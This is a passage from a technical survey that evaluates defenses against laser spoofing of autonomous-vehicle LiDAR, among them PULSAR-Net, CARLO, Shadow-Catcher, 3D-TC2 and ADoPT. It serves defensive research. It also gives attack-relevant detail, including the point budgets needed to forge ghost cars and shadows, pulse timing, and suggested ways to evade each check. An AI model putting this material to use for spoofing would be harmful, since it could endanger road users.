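Fingerprinting also did little against fake cars. When the researchers kept a random 100 points of the fake car, to represent the few that pass the check, the attack's success rate fell by only 3% on average. It fell substantially only when they kept ten points. Sun and colleagues likewise found that detectors accept very sparse cars. The 100-point test probably favored the attacker, though, because a fake car of 2,000 points would keep only about 42 if 2.1% of false points pass, as the XT32 measurements suggest.

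A longer pulse pattern would be harder to match by chance, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. If a sensor sends N pulses per measurement, each can have only 1/N of the power, and the sensor's range falls to roughly 1/√N of its single-pulse range. Sending four pulses instead of one would roughly halve the range.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, kept two pulses and varied their relative strength as well as the gap between them. For each measurement, their prototype chip is designed to choose a random gap Δt and a random strength ratio r, and to accept a pair of echoes only if

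|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε,

where Δt′ and r′ are the measured values and τ and ε are the tolerances. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both echoes equally, so the ratio survives the trip. Attack pulses of equal strength fail the second test even when their gap is right.

The team attacked the prototype indoors with HFR, with a pedestrian 40 m away as the target. With the new check, 73% of the measurements survived, compared with none without it. The researchers scanned the scene twice at two laser strengths and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards, rather than on the chip. They did not compare the result with a check on the gap alone, so it is unclear how much the strength ratio adds. They also did not test A-HFR, and they note that stopping an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require a separate defense, because a relayed pair would carry the right pattern.

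### What the point cloud leaves out

To find the pedestrian after an HFR attack, the sensor has to recover the true echo as well as reject the false ones. The sensor received the true echo, but the point cloud no longer contains it.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 30 m away. The LiDAR receives their echo after 200 nanoseconds and a stronger attack pulse after 340. Its receiver records the strength of the incoming light throughout the measurement, and this record, called the full waveform, contains both peaks. The sensor's processor then picks the strongest peak, converts its time to a distance of 51 m and discards the rest. Software that receives only the point at 51 m cannot tell that there was a weaker echo at 30 m.

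Sensors discard the waveform because it is large. For a scan with 32 beams, 1,800 horizontal directions and 800 time steps, the waveform contains 46 million values, while the range image contains only 57,600 distances.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* describes PULSAR-Net, a repair method that works on the waveform. The researchers first tried two standard filters on attacked point clouds. These filters delete points that have few neighbors or lie unusually far from them. They removed some of the noise but recovered no objects.

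### How PULSAR-Net separates echoes from attack pulses

A single waveform with several peaks does not show which one is real. PULSAR-Net's best clue comes from comparing receivers in LiDARs that fire several lasers at the same moment and record all the echoes together. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor when it reaches the LiDAR, so every receiver records the same false pulses at the same times. The true echoes usually arrive at different times because each laser hits a different spot. If one receiver has peaks at 133 and 340 nanoseconds, a second at 210 and 340, and a third at 400 and 340, the peak at 340 is probably the attack.

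The obvious method is to average the waveforms recorded together and subtract the average from each. In simulated attacks on nuScenes scans, this recovered fewer than 39% of the points. It left traces of the attack pulses and weakened the true echoes. Neighboring lasers can hit the same flat surface, such as the back of a truck, and then their true echoes arrive together too.

PULSAR-Net instead uses a neural network that can combine several clues, such as the strength and regularity of the pulses. It works in four steps:

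1. The network takes in the waveforms of the whole scan as a 3D block, arranged by beam, horizontal angle and time.
2. It compares each part of the block with others along each of the three directions, which lets it find pulses that match across receivers.
3. It labels each time step in each waveform as background, a true reflection or an attack pulse.
4. The software sets the time steps labeled as attack pulses to zero and converts the strongest remaining peak into a point.

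The researchers first tried having the network produce a clean waveform directly, but this worked worse than having it produce labels. The network processes the scan at reduced resolution, so a waveform it produces loses detail. Labels can be scaled back up and applied to the original waveform, which keeps its detail.

The method recovered 86% of the points when it compared along the three directions, and 68% when it didn't. A detector's score, such as CenterPoint's mAP, depends on those points forming recognizable shapes. The full network processes about 32 scans a second on an RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for a LiDAR that turns ten or twenty times a second.

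### Training on simulated attacks

Driving datasets contain point clouds, not waveforms, and nobody has recorded laser attacks in thousands of traffic scenes, so the researchers built their training data by converting point clouds back into waveforms. They turned each recorded point at distance d into a bell-shaped pulse at time 2d/c, with a height that depends on the point's intensity. They then added noise and an attack pulse about every 100 nanoseconds, randomly shifting each attack pulse by up to 20 nanoseconds and varying its strength. Directions that the sensor scans together received the same attack pulses.

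The experiments used 1,000 training scenes and 100 test scenes made from each of KITTI and nuScenes, with attacks on the 90 degrees in front of the car. A point counts as recovered if it lies within 0.5 m of its original position along the laser ray. The table shows the results on nuScenes, where PointPillars scores an mAP of 69.9 without an attack.

| Lasers fired together | Points recovered | PointPillars mAP after repair |
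|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 82.7% | 60.0 |
| 5 | 86.1% | 63.3 |
| 225 | 86.8% | 64.2 |

Without any defense, only about 3% of the points were correct and the mAP was zero. The researchers claim over 82% recovery for sensors that fire at least four lasers together. With one laser, the method recovered 68% of the points, but PointPillars detected almost nothing. Point recovery is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector will work, because the remaining false points can ruin a car's shape and a recovered point can still be half a meter off.

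Other detectors lost more accuracy. On KITTI, PV-RCNN's mAP was 74.8 without an attack and at most 57.8 after repair.

### Results on a real sensor

The researchers, three of whom work at Sony Semiconductor Solutions, also worked with a major supplier to build a LiDAR that outputs its waveforms and fires 96 lasers together. They attacked it with HFR in four static scenes and three driving scenes of 100 frames each, and labeled 3,106 vehicles between 3.4 and 59 m away. They used the network trained on simulated nuScenes attacks without adjusting it to the new sensor. The table shows the mAP of three detectors.

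| Scene | Condition | PointPillars | CenterPoint | PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | No attack | 49.7 | 67.1 | 44.0 |
| Static | Attacked | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Static | Attacked, then repaired | 49.8 | 69.4 | 49.8 |
| Driving | Attacked | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Driving | Attacked, then repaired | 50.7 | 63.1 | 53.8 |

The often-quoted success rates of 92% in static scenes and 73% while driving are the shares of the erased vehicles that CenterPoint, the best of the three detectors, found again after the repair. The researchers used a lenient IoU threshold of 0.4. For a car 3.9 m long, a box of the right size could be 1.6 m too far forward and still count.

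These results are good evidence that training on simulated attacks carries over to a real sensor. The evidence is less clear for the driving tests, where the vehicles moved at up to 30.5 km/h. The team could not repeat the same drives without the attack, so some of the missing 27% may be vehicles CenterPoint would have missed even without the attack. In the static scenes, repaired scans scored slightly higher than unattacked ones. The researchers credit the extra information in the waveform, but with only four scenes the difference could be chance.

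### Limits of repairing the waveform

A carmaker cannot add PULSAR-Net to a LiDAR that outputs only points, so the manufacturer has to provide access to the waveforms. The sensor also has to fire several lasers together. Five of the nine LiDARs studied by Sato and colleagues, including the XT32, Helios and Horizon, fire one at a time. Some other recent sensors meet this requirement, such as the Hesai AT128P, which fires 16 together.

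The real-world tests covered one sensor and one attack. The researchers describe their simulated attack as stronger than both HFR and A-HFR, but this seems doubtful for A-HFR. HFR normally sends a million pulses a second, and Sato and colleagues report that A-HFR can fire more than 25 times as fast. That would put its pulses less than 40 nanoseconds apart, compared with about 100 in the training data. Denser pulses should also make repair harder, because an echo that arrives at the same time as an attack pulse is deleted with it.

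An attacker could defeat the method by sending different pulses to different receivers. The researchers consider this impractical because it would require several beams no more than 1 mm wide, aimed at a moving sensor from as far as 100 m away.

They did not study how often the repair creates ghost objects while driving, although false boxes do lower the mAP. They recommend switching the repair on only after a separate program detects an attack, and they expect the car to slow down or move to a safe place in the meantime. The repaired scan would then only have to be good enough for the car to stop safely.

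Like the other sensor-level protections, waveform repair does not help against attacks that use physical objects. PULSAR-Net would correctly keep the echoes from cardboard on a car's roof, and a mirror on the road creates no false pulse for it to remove.

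## Can occlusion and shadows expose a fake car?

A solid car stops every laser pulse that hits it, so a genuine scan has almost no points behind the car along the same rays. The road there appears as an empty patch, the car's shadow. An attacker who fakes a car with 60 points replaces the true returns on only 60 rays, while hundreds of other rays aimed at the same place travel on and hit the road, a wall or another car. Software can look for those extra returns in an ordinary point cloud, so this kind of check needs no new hardware.

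### Counting the rays that pass through a box

CARLO, the occlusion check by Sun and colleagues, examines each box that the detector reports. It starts with a quick test, laser penetration detection. The software collects every point recorded along the rays that cross the box, sorts them by whether they lie in front of the box, inside it or behind it, and computes

g = (points behind the box) / (all points along these rays).

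The table works this out with invented counts for a box 6 m ahead that 600 rays cross.

| | Fully visible car | Half-hidden car | Ghost of 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in front of the box | 0 | 450 | 0 |
| Points inside the box | 570 | 140 | 300 (60 fake, 240 from the road) |
| Points behind the box | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| g | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

When a real car is in full view, a few LiDAR rays still pass through its bounding box, because a box never fits a car exactly. A half-hidden car returns few points, but the object in front of it blocks the missing rays. A fake car that copies the points of a half-hidden car has no such object in front of it, so the remaining rays go straight through its box.

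Points from the road make this test less reliable. If the sensor sits 1.7 m above the road, a ray that enters the box less than about 0.7 m up hits the road before it leaves the box. That point counts as inside the box, which lowers the ghost's g. Sun and colleagues found that g cleanly separated real cars from fake ones when the boxes were exact. When they allowed for box errors down to an IoU of 0.7, the two ranges overlapped, which they traced to ground points.

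CARLO therefore has a slower test, free space detection. It divides the box into 25 cm cells and follows each ray from the sensor to the point it recorded. Any cell that a ray crosses on the way must contain only air. The test computes

f = (cells that rays crossed) / (all cells in the box).

A box 4 m long, 1.5 m wide and 1.5 m high has 16 × 6 × 6 = 576 cells. If the rays cross 60 of them before hitting a real car, f is 0.10. If they cross 400 cells in a fake car's box, f is 0.69. The ranges of f for real and fake cars did not overlap, even when the boxes were inaccurate. But the test takes about 100 ms per car, which is the whole interval between two scans.

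To save time, CARLO accepts a box if g is very low, rejects it if g is very high, and runs the free-space test only on the boxes in between. It averaged 8.5 ms per vehicle. Since the quick test takes about 5 ms, roughly one box in 30 must have needed the free-space test. Sun and colleagues set the thresholds using real cars from KITTI's training scans and 600 simulated fakes.

### How CARLO did against ghosts

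The team inserted ghosts of up to 200 points each, 5–8 m ahead in KITTI scans. With CARLO in place, the mean success rate across Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN fell from about 80% to 5.5%, and it stayed below 9.5% for the largest ghosts. The detector had drawn badly fitting boxes around the ghosts that got past CARLO. Those errors were random, so an attacker would find them hard to exploit.

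At least 99.5% of the objects CARLO rejected were ghosts, and the rest were real cars at least 40 m away. But every scan in the test contained a ghost, so one wrong rejection for every 200 or so ghosts means losing a real car about once every 200 scans, or every 20 seconds of driving. Precision would be lower on an ordinary drive, where there are no ghosts to reject. CARLO also removes some of the detector's own mistakes, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle, which is why AP rose slightly.

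Sun and colleagues then tested CARLO on Apollo against attackers with white-box access. Attacks optimized with the 2019 method by Cao and colleagues succeeded less than 5% of the time. The optimizer tended to lift the fake points slightly, which left them isolated in the air and easier to reject.

In an adaptive attack on CARLO, the optimizer also tried to minimize the size of the detector's box, to shift f toward the values of real cars. This failed too, but the optimizer could only rotate and shift the whole pattern, which barely changes the size of the box. An attacker who could place each point separately might choose positions that block as many rays as possible. The experiment rules out this approach but gives little information about other ways around CARLO.

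### SVF puts the check inside the detector

In the range image, or front view, a partly hidden car appears next to the object hiding it, so a network that reads this view can learn which objects block others. A sparse fake car also looks odd in this view because its points are scattered among returns from the background.

Two designs, MV3D and MVF, already combined the front view with other views. Sun and colleagues rebuilt both on top of PointPillars and found them as easy to fool as PointPillars alone. Setting the front-view features to zero lowered AP only a little, because the networks had learned to rely on the other views.

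Sequential view fusion (SVF) makes it harder for a detector to ignore the front view. A separate network uses the range image to estimate the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. SVF attaches that probability to the point, and an ordinary detector, retrained on points with this added value, then predicts the bounding boxes.

The table gives AP for cars at KITTI's moderate difficulty. CARLO's success rate is an average over three detectors, and SVF's is an average over two.

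| | PointPillars AP | PointRCNN AP | Mean ghost success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76.87 | 78.58 | about 80% |
| CARLO | 78.60 | 78.61 | 5.5% |
| SVF | 74.12 | 76.56 | 2.3% |

SVF stopped more fake cars than CARLO, but it lowered AP by two to three points and requires retraining the detector. CARLO works with any detector without modifying it.

Sun and colleagues could not retrain Apollo, so their adaptive test of SVF attacked only the front-view network. Points from real vehicles had an average probability of about 0.73. Ghosts that fooled Apollo stayed below 0.08, and ghosts optimized against the front-view network never reached 0.2. Here too, the optimizer could only rotate and shift a fixed pattern.

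### Checking the shadow itself

CARLO was built for cars. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou et al., 2020) tried its own implementation of CARLO on pedestrians, and neither test worked well. The values of g for real and fake pedestrians overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. For the free-space test, the study moved 60 real pedestrians to 6 m ahead and made a second version of each with only 60 points. In both versions, f was zero for most pedestrians, because a person's box holds few cells and the person's points fill most of them. An average pedestrian in KITTI has 206 points, so a laser that can add 200 has almost enough to copy a whole person.

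Shadow-Catcher instead checks the road behind the object. To test whether real objects cast usable shadows, the researchers marked the shadows by hand in 120 KITTI scans and found one behind 597 of 607 objects. The other ten stood directly in front of something else, such as a person in front of a car.

The software works out where the shadow should be from the detector's box. Seen from above, it draws a line from the LiDAR to each corner of the box, and the two outermost lines mark the sides of the shadow. Similar triangles give its length,

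l = d · h / (H − h),

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H is the sensor's. With a sensor at 1.7 m, a child 1.2 m tall and 8 m away casts a shadow 19 m long. A car 1.5 m high whose far side is 10 m away casts one of 75 m. Anything as tall as the sensor casts a shadow that continues to the end of the LiDAR's range.

A tall truck farther back can rise above the shadow and return points, so Shadow-Catcher checks only a layer just above the road. A layer 20 cm high worked best.

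Even genuine shadows contain some stray points, and rain may add more, so the software weighs points by position. Let s be how far along the shadow a point lies, from 0 at the object to 1 at the far end, and let m be how far it lies from the center line, from 0 at the center to 1 at the edge. The point's weight is

w = 0.5^(s/α) · 0.5^(m/α),

where α sets how quickly the weight falls. The software rescales the weights so that the lowest possible value becomes 0 and the highest stays 1, then averages them over all points in the shadow. It treats an average above 0.2 as suspicious. If α is 0.5, for example, a point right behind the object on the center line scores 1, a point in a far corner scores 0, and a point halfway in both directions scores 0.2.

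Because the score is an average, a single point in the worst place can raise it to 1, so an attacker could make a real car look suspicious by adding one point behind it. Hau and colleagues call this an invalidation attack. To catch it, they added a second stage that groups nearby points into clusters and gives a small classifier the number of clusters and their average size. The road behind a ghost is still visible and produces many clusters, while a few points added behind a real car produce few or none.

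### Accuracy, false alarms and evasion

Hau and colleagues tested Shadow-Catcher on 600 KITTI scans, each with one ghost car, pedestrian or cyclist 5–8 m ahead. The first stage caught 94% of the ghosts and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real objects. The hand-marked scans had about five objects each, so at that rate the first stage would flag a real object in roughly one scan in three. The second stage corrects some of these errors, since it distinguished ghost shadows from genuine ones with about 96% accuracy.

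Most of Shadow-Catcher's mistakes were missed ghosts in places where the LiDAR already had no road points, or false alarms on real objects with a larger object close behind them. The test took its boxes from labels instead of a detector, so it could not show whether badly fitting boxes, which caused CARLO's remaining errors, would also affect Shadow-Catcher.

Processing took 3 to 6 ms for a real object and 17 to 20 ms for a ghost. The paper claims a speed-up of at least 2.17 times over CARLO, but that figure compares its worst-case time for a ghost car, 46.6 ms, with the 100 ms CARLO's free-space test takes. CARLO seldom needs that test and averages 8.5 ms per vehicle, though this was measured on different hardware.

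The evasion test assumed an attacker who knows the classifier and can put false points anywhere in a real car's shadow. If the shadow was empty, the attacker needed at least 200 points to make the classifier label the car a ghost. That result applies to the about 86% of genuine shadows in the data that had no clusters. The other 14% already contained some clusters, so an attacker would probably need fewer points.

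### Finding a hidden car from its shadow

Shadow-Catcher can only check objects that the detector has reported. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, by three of the same researchers, runs the process in reverse to find objects that the detector missed:

1. The software takes an area 10 m wide and 30 m long in front of the car, keeps a thin layer near the ground, and divides it into 30 cm cells.
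2. It groups the empty cells into shadows.
3. It traces rays from the LiDAR to each shadow and collects the points along them.
4. It discards the points inside boxes that the detector has reported, and groups the rest into unidentified obstacles.

On 7,480 KITTI scans, the method matched shadows to 10,259 of 10,426 labeled objects, or 98.4%. The objects it missed were at the edge of the search area, and their shadows fell outside it. The false positive rate was 11.9%, but many of the false positives were road dividers and traffic light posts, which are real obstacles.

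The method locates obstacles only roughly. Its boxes overlapped the true ones with an average IoU of 0.33, and the nearest edge was off by 1.8 m on average. It took 36.5 seconds per scan, about 365 times too slow to keep up with a LiDAR that turns ten times a second. The researchers suggest using it to analyze recordings.

The team simulated a hidden car by deleting its label, so the scans contained no roof objects or laser interference, and the 98.4% does not measure success against attacks. The approach should work against roof objects but not against a laser that erases every point on the car. An attacker could also fill the shadow with injected points, a case the researchers left for future work.

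A simpler method, comparing the detector's boxes with the groups of nearby points that Autoware already forms, may work nearly as well. The researchers acknowledge this and present shadows as additional evidence.

### Asking whether each part looks real

Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising “Wraith”*, doubted that fixed rules could work in real traffic. They compared 1,000 real cars from KITTI with 1,000 forged ones. The density of points on the real cars fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance, while the density on the forged cars was unrelated to distance. But some nearby real cars had sparse points because another vehicle partly hid them, so a rule that rejects sparse nearby cars would delete them along with the forged ones.

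This is a good argument against a rule based on density alone, but a weaker one against CARLO, which also counts the points on whatever stands in front. In the invented example, the half-hidden car had the lowest g of the three.

Their alternative is a small neural network, the local objectness predictor. It divides the scene into vertical pillars with a 1 m by 1 m base and predicts whether the points in each pillar belong to part of a real object. The network takes in each point's position, intensity, offset from the pillar's center and distance from the sensor. The distance lets it learn how dense a real surface should be at that range. Any detection dataset can supply the training labels, since a pillar counts as real if it overlaps a labeled box.

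When the detector reports an object, the software calculates the share of pillars under its box that look real and deletes the box if the share is below a threshold. For example, if only four of a box's ten pillars look real, the share is 0.4, so the software deletes the box when the threshold is 0.5.

The researchers also argue that forged cars look less convincing in their parts than as a whole. For 87% of the forged cars, the half of the parts that differed most from a real car differed by more than the whole car did. That result was very likely from the start because they picked the worst half. When they averaged over all parts, the share was 56%.

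Xiao and colleagues tested the predictor with PointPillars, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN against three attacks: Sun's sparse copies of real cars, a version of the 2019 optimized attack, and a digital version of a 3D-printed roadside object. Each attack could add at most 200 points. The predictor removed at least 70% of the forged cars in most cases. They report that the best earlier defense removed less than 30%, with a similar loss of accuracy.

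The next table shows how the defenses affected PointPillars on clean KITTI scans. The times include the detector itself.

| Defense | AP for cars | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.34 | 0.06 s |
| CARLO, penetration test only (threshold 0.7) | 71.58 | 0.50 s |
| CARLO, free-space test only (threshold 0.7) | 72.03 | 2.46 s |
| Shadow-Catcher (threshold 0.2) | 50.58 | 0.09 s |
| Shadow-Catcher (threshold 0.4) | 77.41 | 0.09 s |
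| Local objectness predictor, smaller network | 72.86 | 1.34 s |
| Local objectness predictor, larger network | 73.63 | 1.59 s |

Hau and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.2 for Shadow-Catcher, and here it lowered AP by almost 22 points. If that result is right, the defense would delete many real cars from the detector's output in ordinary driving. But Xiao and colleagues write that Shadow-Catcher scores points inside the object's box, while Hau and colleagues score points in the shadow behind it. Xiao and colleagues also describe CARLO's free-space test as checking which cells contain points, not which cells the rays crossed, and they tested CARLO's two parts separately. The comparison may therefore be a poor guide to how the original versions of CARLO and Shadow-Catcher perform.

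The predictor in this table takes more than a second per scan, which is far too slow for driving. A version that checks only the pillars that contain points and touch a reported box added 9 ms per scan in Apollo 6.0. In Apollo's simulator, it cut the success rate of ghost attacks from 54% to zero. The simulated car braked hard in two of 15 drives without the predictor and in none with it, but 15 drives are too few to show that the difference is real.

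Xiao and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack with full access to the predictor. It adjusted the ghost's points to raise the detector's confidence and the predictor's score together. The ranges cover two networks and two voting thresholds.

| Detector | Success without the predictor | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 45–46% | 13–22% |
| PointRCNN | 9% | 3–5% |
| PV-RCNN | 13% | 6–7% |

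On PointPillars, the weakest setting of the defense still let through almost half of the ghosts that had worked before. The other two rows are less informative because the attack seldom worked even without the predictor. The team adapted only the optimized attack. Sun's method needs no optimization, but an attacker could run a large collection of recorded cars through a copy of the predictor and keep those it accepts, and testing this would take little work.

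### Attackers with more points

These defenses all assume that the attacker cannot add enough points to imitate a solid object. In *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that CARLO and Shadow-Catcher take the point cloud as given, so a spoofer whose false points have the right relationships to one another will get past them, but they did not test this against either defense. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness against an attacker who can add about 1,500 points.

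The number of points a fake car needs to cast a full shadow depends on its distance, because the points must cover every ray that a real car there would block. Hau and colleagues counted the points in KITTI scans, which come from a 64-beam LiDAR.

| Distance | Road, 2 m × 2 m patch | Average car | Average pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 859 | 2,040 | 455 |
| 10–15 m | 288 | 865 | 207 |
| 15–20 m | 196 | 405 | 99 |
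| 20–25 m | 103 | 208 | 62 |
| 45–50 m | 10 | 36 | 16 |

From these counts, they concluded that an attacker with 200 points could forge a realistic shadow beyond about 10 m, and they limited their claims to shorter distances.

Lasers have improved since then. In the road test by Sato and colleagues, the ghost wall at 20 to 30 m had about five times as many points as a car at 20 to 25 m has in KITTI. The victim's LiDAR had only 32 beams, so imitating a car would probably take even fewer points than a car returns in KITTI. Within 10 m, though, the wall had far fewer points than a car returns at that range.

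At 60 km/h, a car must start braking while the ghost is still well beyond Shadow-Catcher's reliable range. A check that works within 10 m is more useful at low speed, or when a ghost keeps a car from moving off after stopping at a red light.

CARLO's free-space test probably weakens with distance too, because it counts a cell as free only if a ray crosses it. At 50 m, neighboring beams of Waymo's main LiDAR are about 27 cm apart, which is wider than a 25 cm cell. Rays would therefore miss many cells, which would count as solid and make a distant ghost look more like a car. Sun and colleagues tested ghosts only at 5–8 m.

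### Real objects that look fake

A rule that all real objects obey in principle can still fail on a real scan, because the scan has a limited number of rays and the box around the object fits imperfectly.

Small objects are hard for these defenses at any range. In the pedestrian tests, CARLO could not reliably separate real people from fake ones, so a system that applied its car thresholds to pedestrians might reject real people. The local objectness predictor raised PointRCNN's precision for pedestrians and cyclists on clean scans. But precision does not count missed objects, so we can't tell from this gain whether the predictor also deleted real people.

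A defense is less likely to mistake a partly hidden car for a fake if it takes account of the object in front, as CARLO does. An object with another close behind it is harder to check. When a pedestrian stands just in front of a van, the van fills the place where the pedestrian's shadow should be, and Shadow-Catcher may flag the pedestrian as fake. Hau and colleagues consider this tolerable because the software will still confirm the larger object behind. The car would then stop for the van, but the pedestrian is closer and may step away from the van.

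Each stray point behind a car's box raises g more when the car is distant, because distant cars return fewer points. The average car at 45 to 50 m returns 36 points, so 36 points behind its box are enough to raise g to 0.5. At 6 m, it would take hundreds. The real cars that CARLO rejected were all at least 40 m away, and Xiao and colleagues report that their predictor is also uncertain about distant vehicles.

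Xiao and colleagues argue that such errors do little harm because a tracker follows objects from frame to frame. At 30 frames a second, a typical tracker starts following a new object after six frames in a row and drops it only after 60 frames without a match. A ghost therefore needs to last just 0.2 seconds to affect the car's plans, while a real car has to go undetected for two seconds before the plans ignore it. They put the chance that the predictor deletes a distant car in several consecutive frames at less than 0.1%.

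This protects a car that the tracker is already following, but a distant car that the defense rejects from the start may never reach six frames in a row. Errors are also likely to repeat, since a car that is far away and half hidden in one frame usually still is in the next.

Sun and colleagues argue that a car more than 40 m away does not affect immediate driving decisions. That is reasonable in a city, but on a highway the software may have to act on a stationary car at that distance, because a car braking hard at 8 m/s² from 100 km/h needs 48 m to stop.

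## Can motion or a second viewpoint expose an attack?

Real objects persist from one scan to the next and move smoothly. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m between scans taken a tenth of a second apart, so software that tracks cars can predict fairly well where they will be in the next scan. A fake object that a laser suddenly creates in the middle of the road has no earlier positions. Shadow checks cannot use this clue because they examine one scan at a time. Multi-frame detectors do receive earlier scans, but they rely mostly on the newest one, so a motion check has to be a separate step.

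A second viewpoint can expose a fake object because a laser aimed at one LiDAR changes only that sensor's scan. Another LiDAR or a camera still records the empty road.

### Predicting where the cars should be

You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, introduced a motion check called 3D-TC2. It works in four steps:

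1. An ordinary detector, PointPillars or SECOND, finds the objects in the newest scan.
2. A second network, MotionNet, reads the 20 scans before it and predicts what the scene should look like now. Its output is an overhead grid that labels each cell as vehicle, bike, pedestrian, other or background.
3. The software flattens the detector's boxes and lays them over this grid.
4. For each box, it counts the labels of the cells inside. If the most common label differs from the detector's class, it flags the object as a possible ghost.

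Suppose the detector reports a car whose box covers 120 cells. If the car was there a moment ago, MotionNet might label 100 of the cells as vehicle and 20 as background, and the box passes. If the road was empty, MotionNet labels nearly all 120 as background, and the software flags the box.

The researchers tested this on ten nuScenes scenes of about 20 seconds each. They added one ghost of at most 200 points to each of 362 scans, 5–8 m ahead of the car, and left the earlier scans clean.

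| Ghost | Detector | Ghosts the detector reported | Of those, flagged by 3D-TC2 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | PointPillars | 97.5% | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| Car | SECOND | 96.4% | 98.3% | 92.2% |
| Pedestrian | PointPillars | 89.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% |
| Pedestrian | SECOND | 43.7% | 47.5% | 77.1% |
| Cyclist | PointPillars | 94.2% | 95.0% | 97.2% |
| Cyclist | SECOND | 94.8% | 45.8% | 93.8% |

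The check caught over 98% of spoofed cars, with a recall of 91% to 92%. You et al. describe recall as how well the check identifies both spoofed and genuine objects, and give no separate false alarm rate.

The 3D-TC2 paper attributes the weaker results for small objects to MotionNet, which classifies about 77% of pedestrians and 19% of cyclists correctly. In unattacked scans, over 80% of the cells inside vehicles' boxes were labeled as vehicle, but only 1% to 10% of the cells inside cyclists' boxes were labeled correctly. 3D-TC2's counting rule should then flag nearly every cyclist the detector reports, real or fake. The recall figures do not fit that, so the cyclist results are hard to trust.

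The reported speed is 41 scans a second. The detector and MotionNet run in parallel, so each scan takes as long as the slower network, here MotionNet at 19 ms, plus 5 ms for the comparison. The researchers took the networks' times from the papers that introduced them instead of measuring them. With SECOND as the detector, which takes 50 ms, the same calculation gives about 18 scans a second, enough for a LiDAR that turns ten times a second.

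The test's main weakness is that each ghost lasted for a single scan. The threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the defense, and such an attacker would keep the laser on, so from the second scan onward the ghost would be part of the history that MotionNet reads. You et al. left attacks over several scans to future work. They also expect the check to notice a real car that vanishes abruptly, but not one hidden from the start, such as a car with an adversarial object on its roof.

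### Following points instead of boxes

Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) argue in *ADoPT* that any check built on a detector's boxes inherits the detector's errors. A box may fit its object loosely or enclose nothing, especially when the object is small or far away. Their method, ADoPT, compares the points directly, without using the detector.

It first estimates how each point moved between two consecutive scans, which researchers call scene flow. A small neural network assigns a movement f(p) to each point p, and the software fits this network afresh for every pair of scans by minimizing

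L = L_chamfer + 2 · L_coherence.

L_chamfer adds up the squared distances between each moved point and its nearest neighbor in the other scan, in both directions. By itself, this term goes wrong during an attack. The ghost's points have no counterpart in the earlier scan, so the fit drags the points of nearby real objects toward them. The second term counteracts this:

L_coherence = (1/N²) · Σ M(p, q) · ‖f(p) − f(q)‖,

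where M(p, q) is 1 if p and q belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of clustered points. It penalizes movements that would tear an object apart.

With these movements, ADoPT shifts the points of the last ten scans, one second of driving, to where they should be now. It merges them with the newest scan, keeping track of which points are old, and groups neighboring points into clusters. It then discards every cluster that contains an old point. In an ordinary scene, almost nothing should remain. ADoPT treats a large cluster made only of new points as an attack, because no points from the earlier scans match it.

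Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with 3D-TC2 and CARLO on nuScenes. Dense ghosts have up to 200 points and resemble the object they imitate, while sparse ones have up to 64 points and imitate partly hidden cars. The first four rows give the share of attacked scans each defense caught, and the last two give the share of unattacked scans it flagged.

| | CARLO | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | ADoPT |
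|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense car | 48.0% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Dense cyclist | 49.4% | 95.0% | 45.8% | 98.3% |
| Dense pedestrian | 48.0% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 95.2% |
| Sparse car | 54.4% | 53.5% | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| False alarms, dense test | 47.2% | 20.7% | 19.6% | 4.5% |
| False alarms, sparse test | 47.9% | 16.6% | 16.3% | 9.3% |

ADoPT has an advantage on pedestrians and false alarms, but for dense cars it is no better than 3D-TC2. CARLO performs at about chance level here, much worse than Sun and colleagues reported. They set its thresholds on KITTI's 64-beam scans, while nuScenes scans have 32 beams, which may explain part of the gap.

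Even ADoPT's false alarm rate is too high for a moving car to brake at every alarm. At ten scans a second, 4.5% means about 27 false alarms a minute, and 9.3% means about 56. Cho and colleagues also used different clustering settings for the two attacks, requiring at least 17 points no more than 0.25 apart for dense ghosts and at least 9 points no more than 0.75 apart for sparse ones. A defender does not know in advance which attack to expect, and the table does not show how well one setting works against both.

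Speed is a bigger obstacle. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds per scan on an RTX 2080 graphics card, and a car at 10 m/s travels 21 m in that time. Merging points into coarser cells cut the processing time to 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the original accuracy, but the method is still seven times too slow for a LiDAR turning ten times a second.

### A ghost that moves like a real car

Cho and colleagues, like You and colleagues, tested ghosts that lasted for one scan. But a laser can keep firing for seconds, and the ghost's movement between scans might then expose it. If the victim drives at 10 m/s and scans ten times a second, it advances 1 m between scans.

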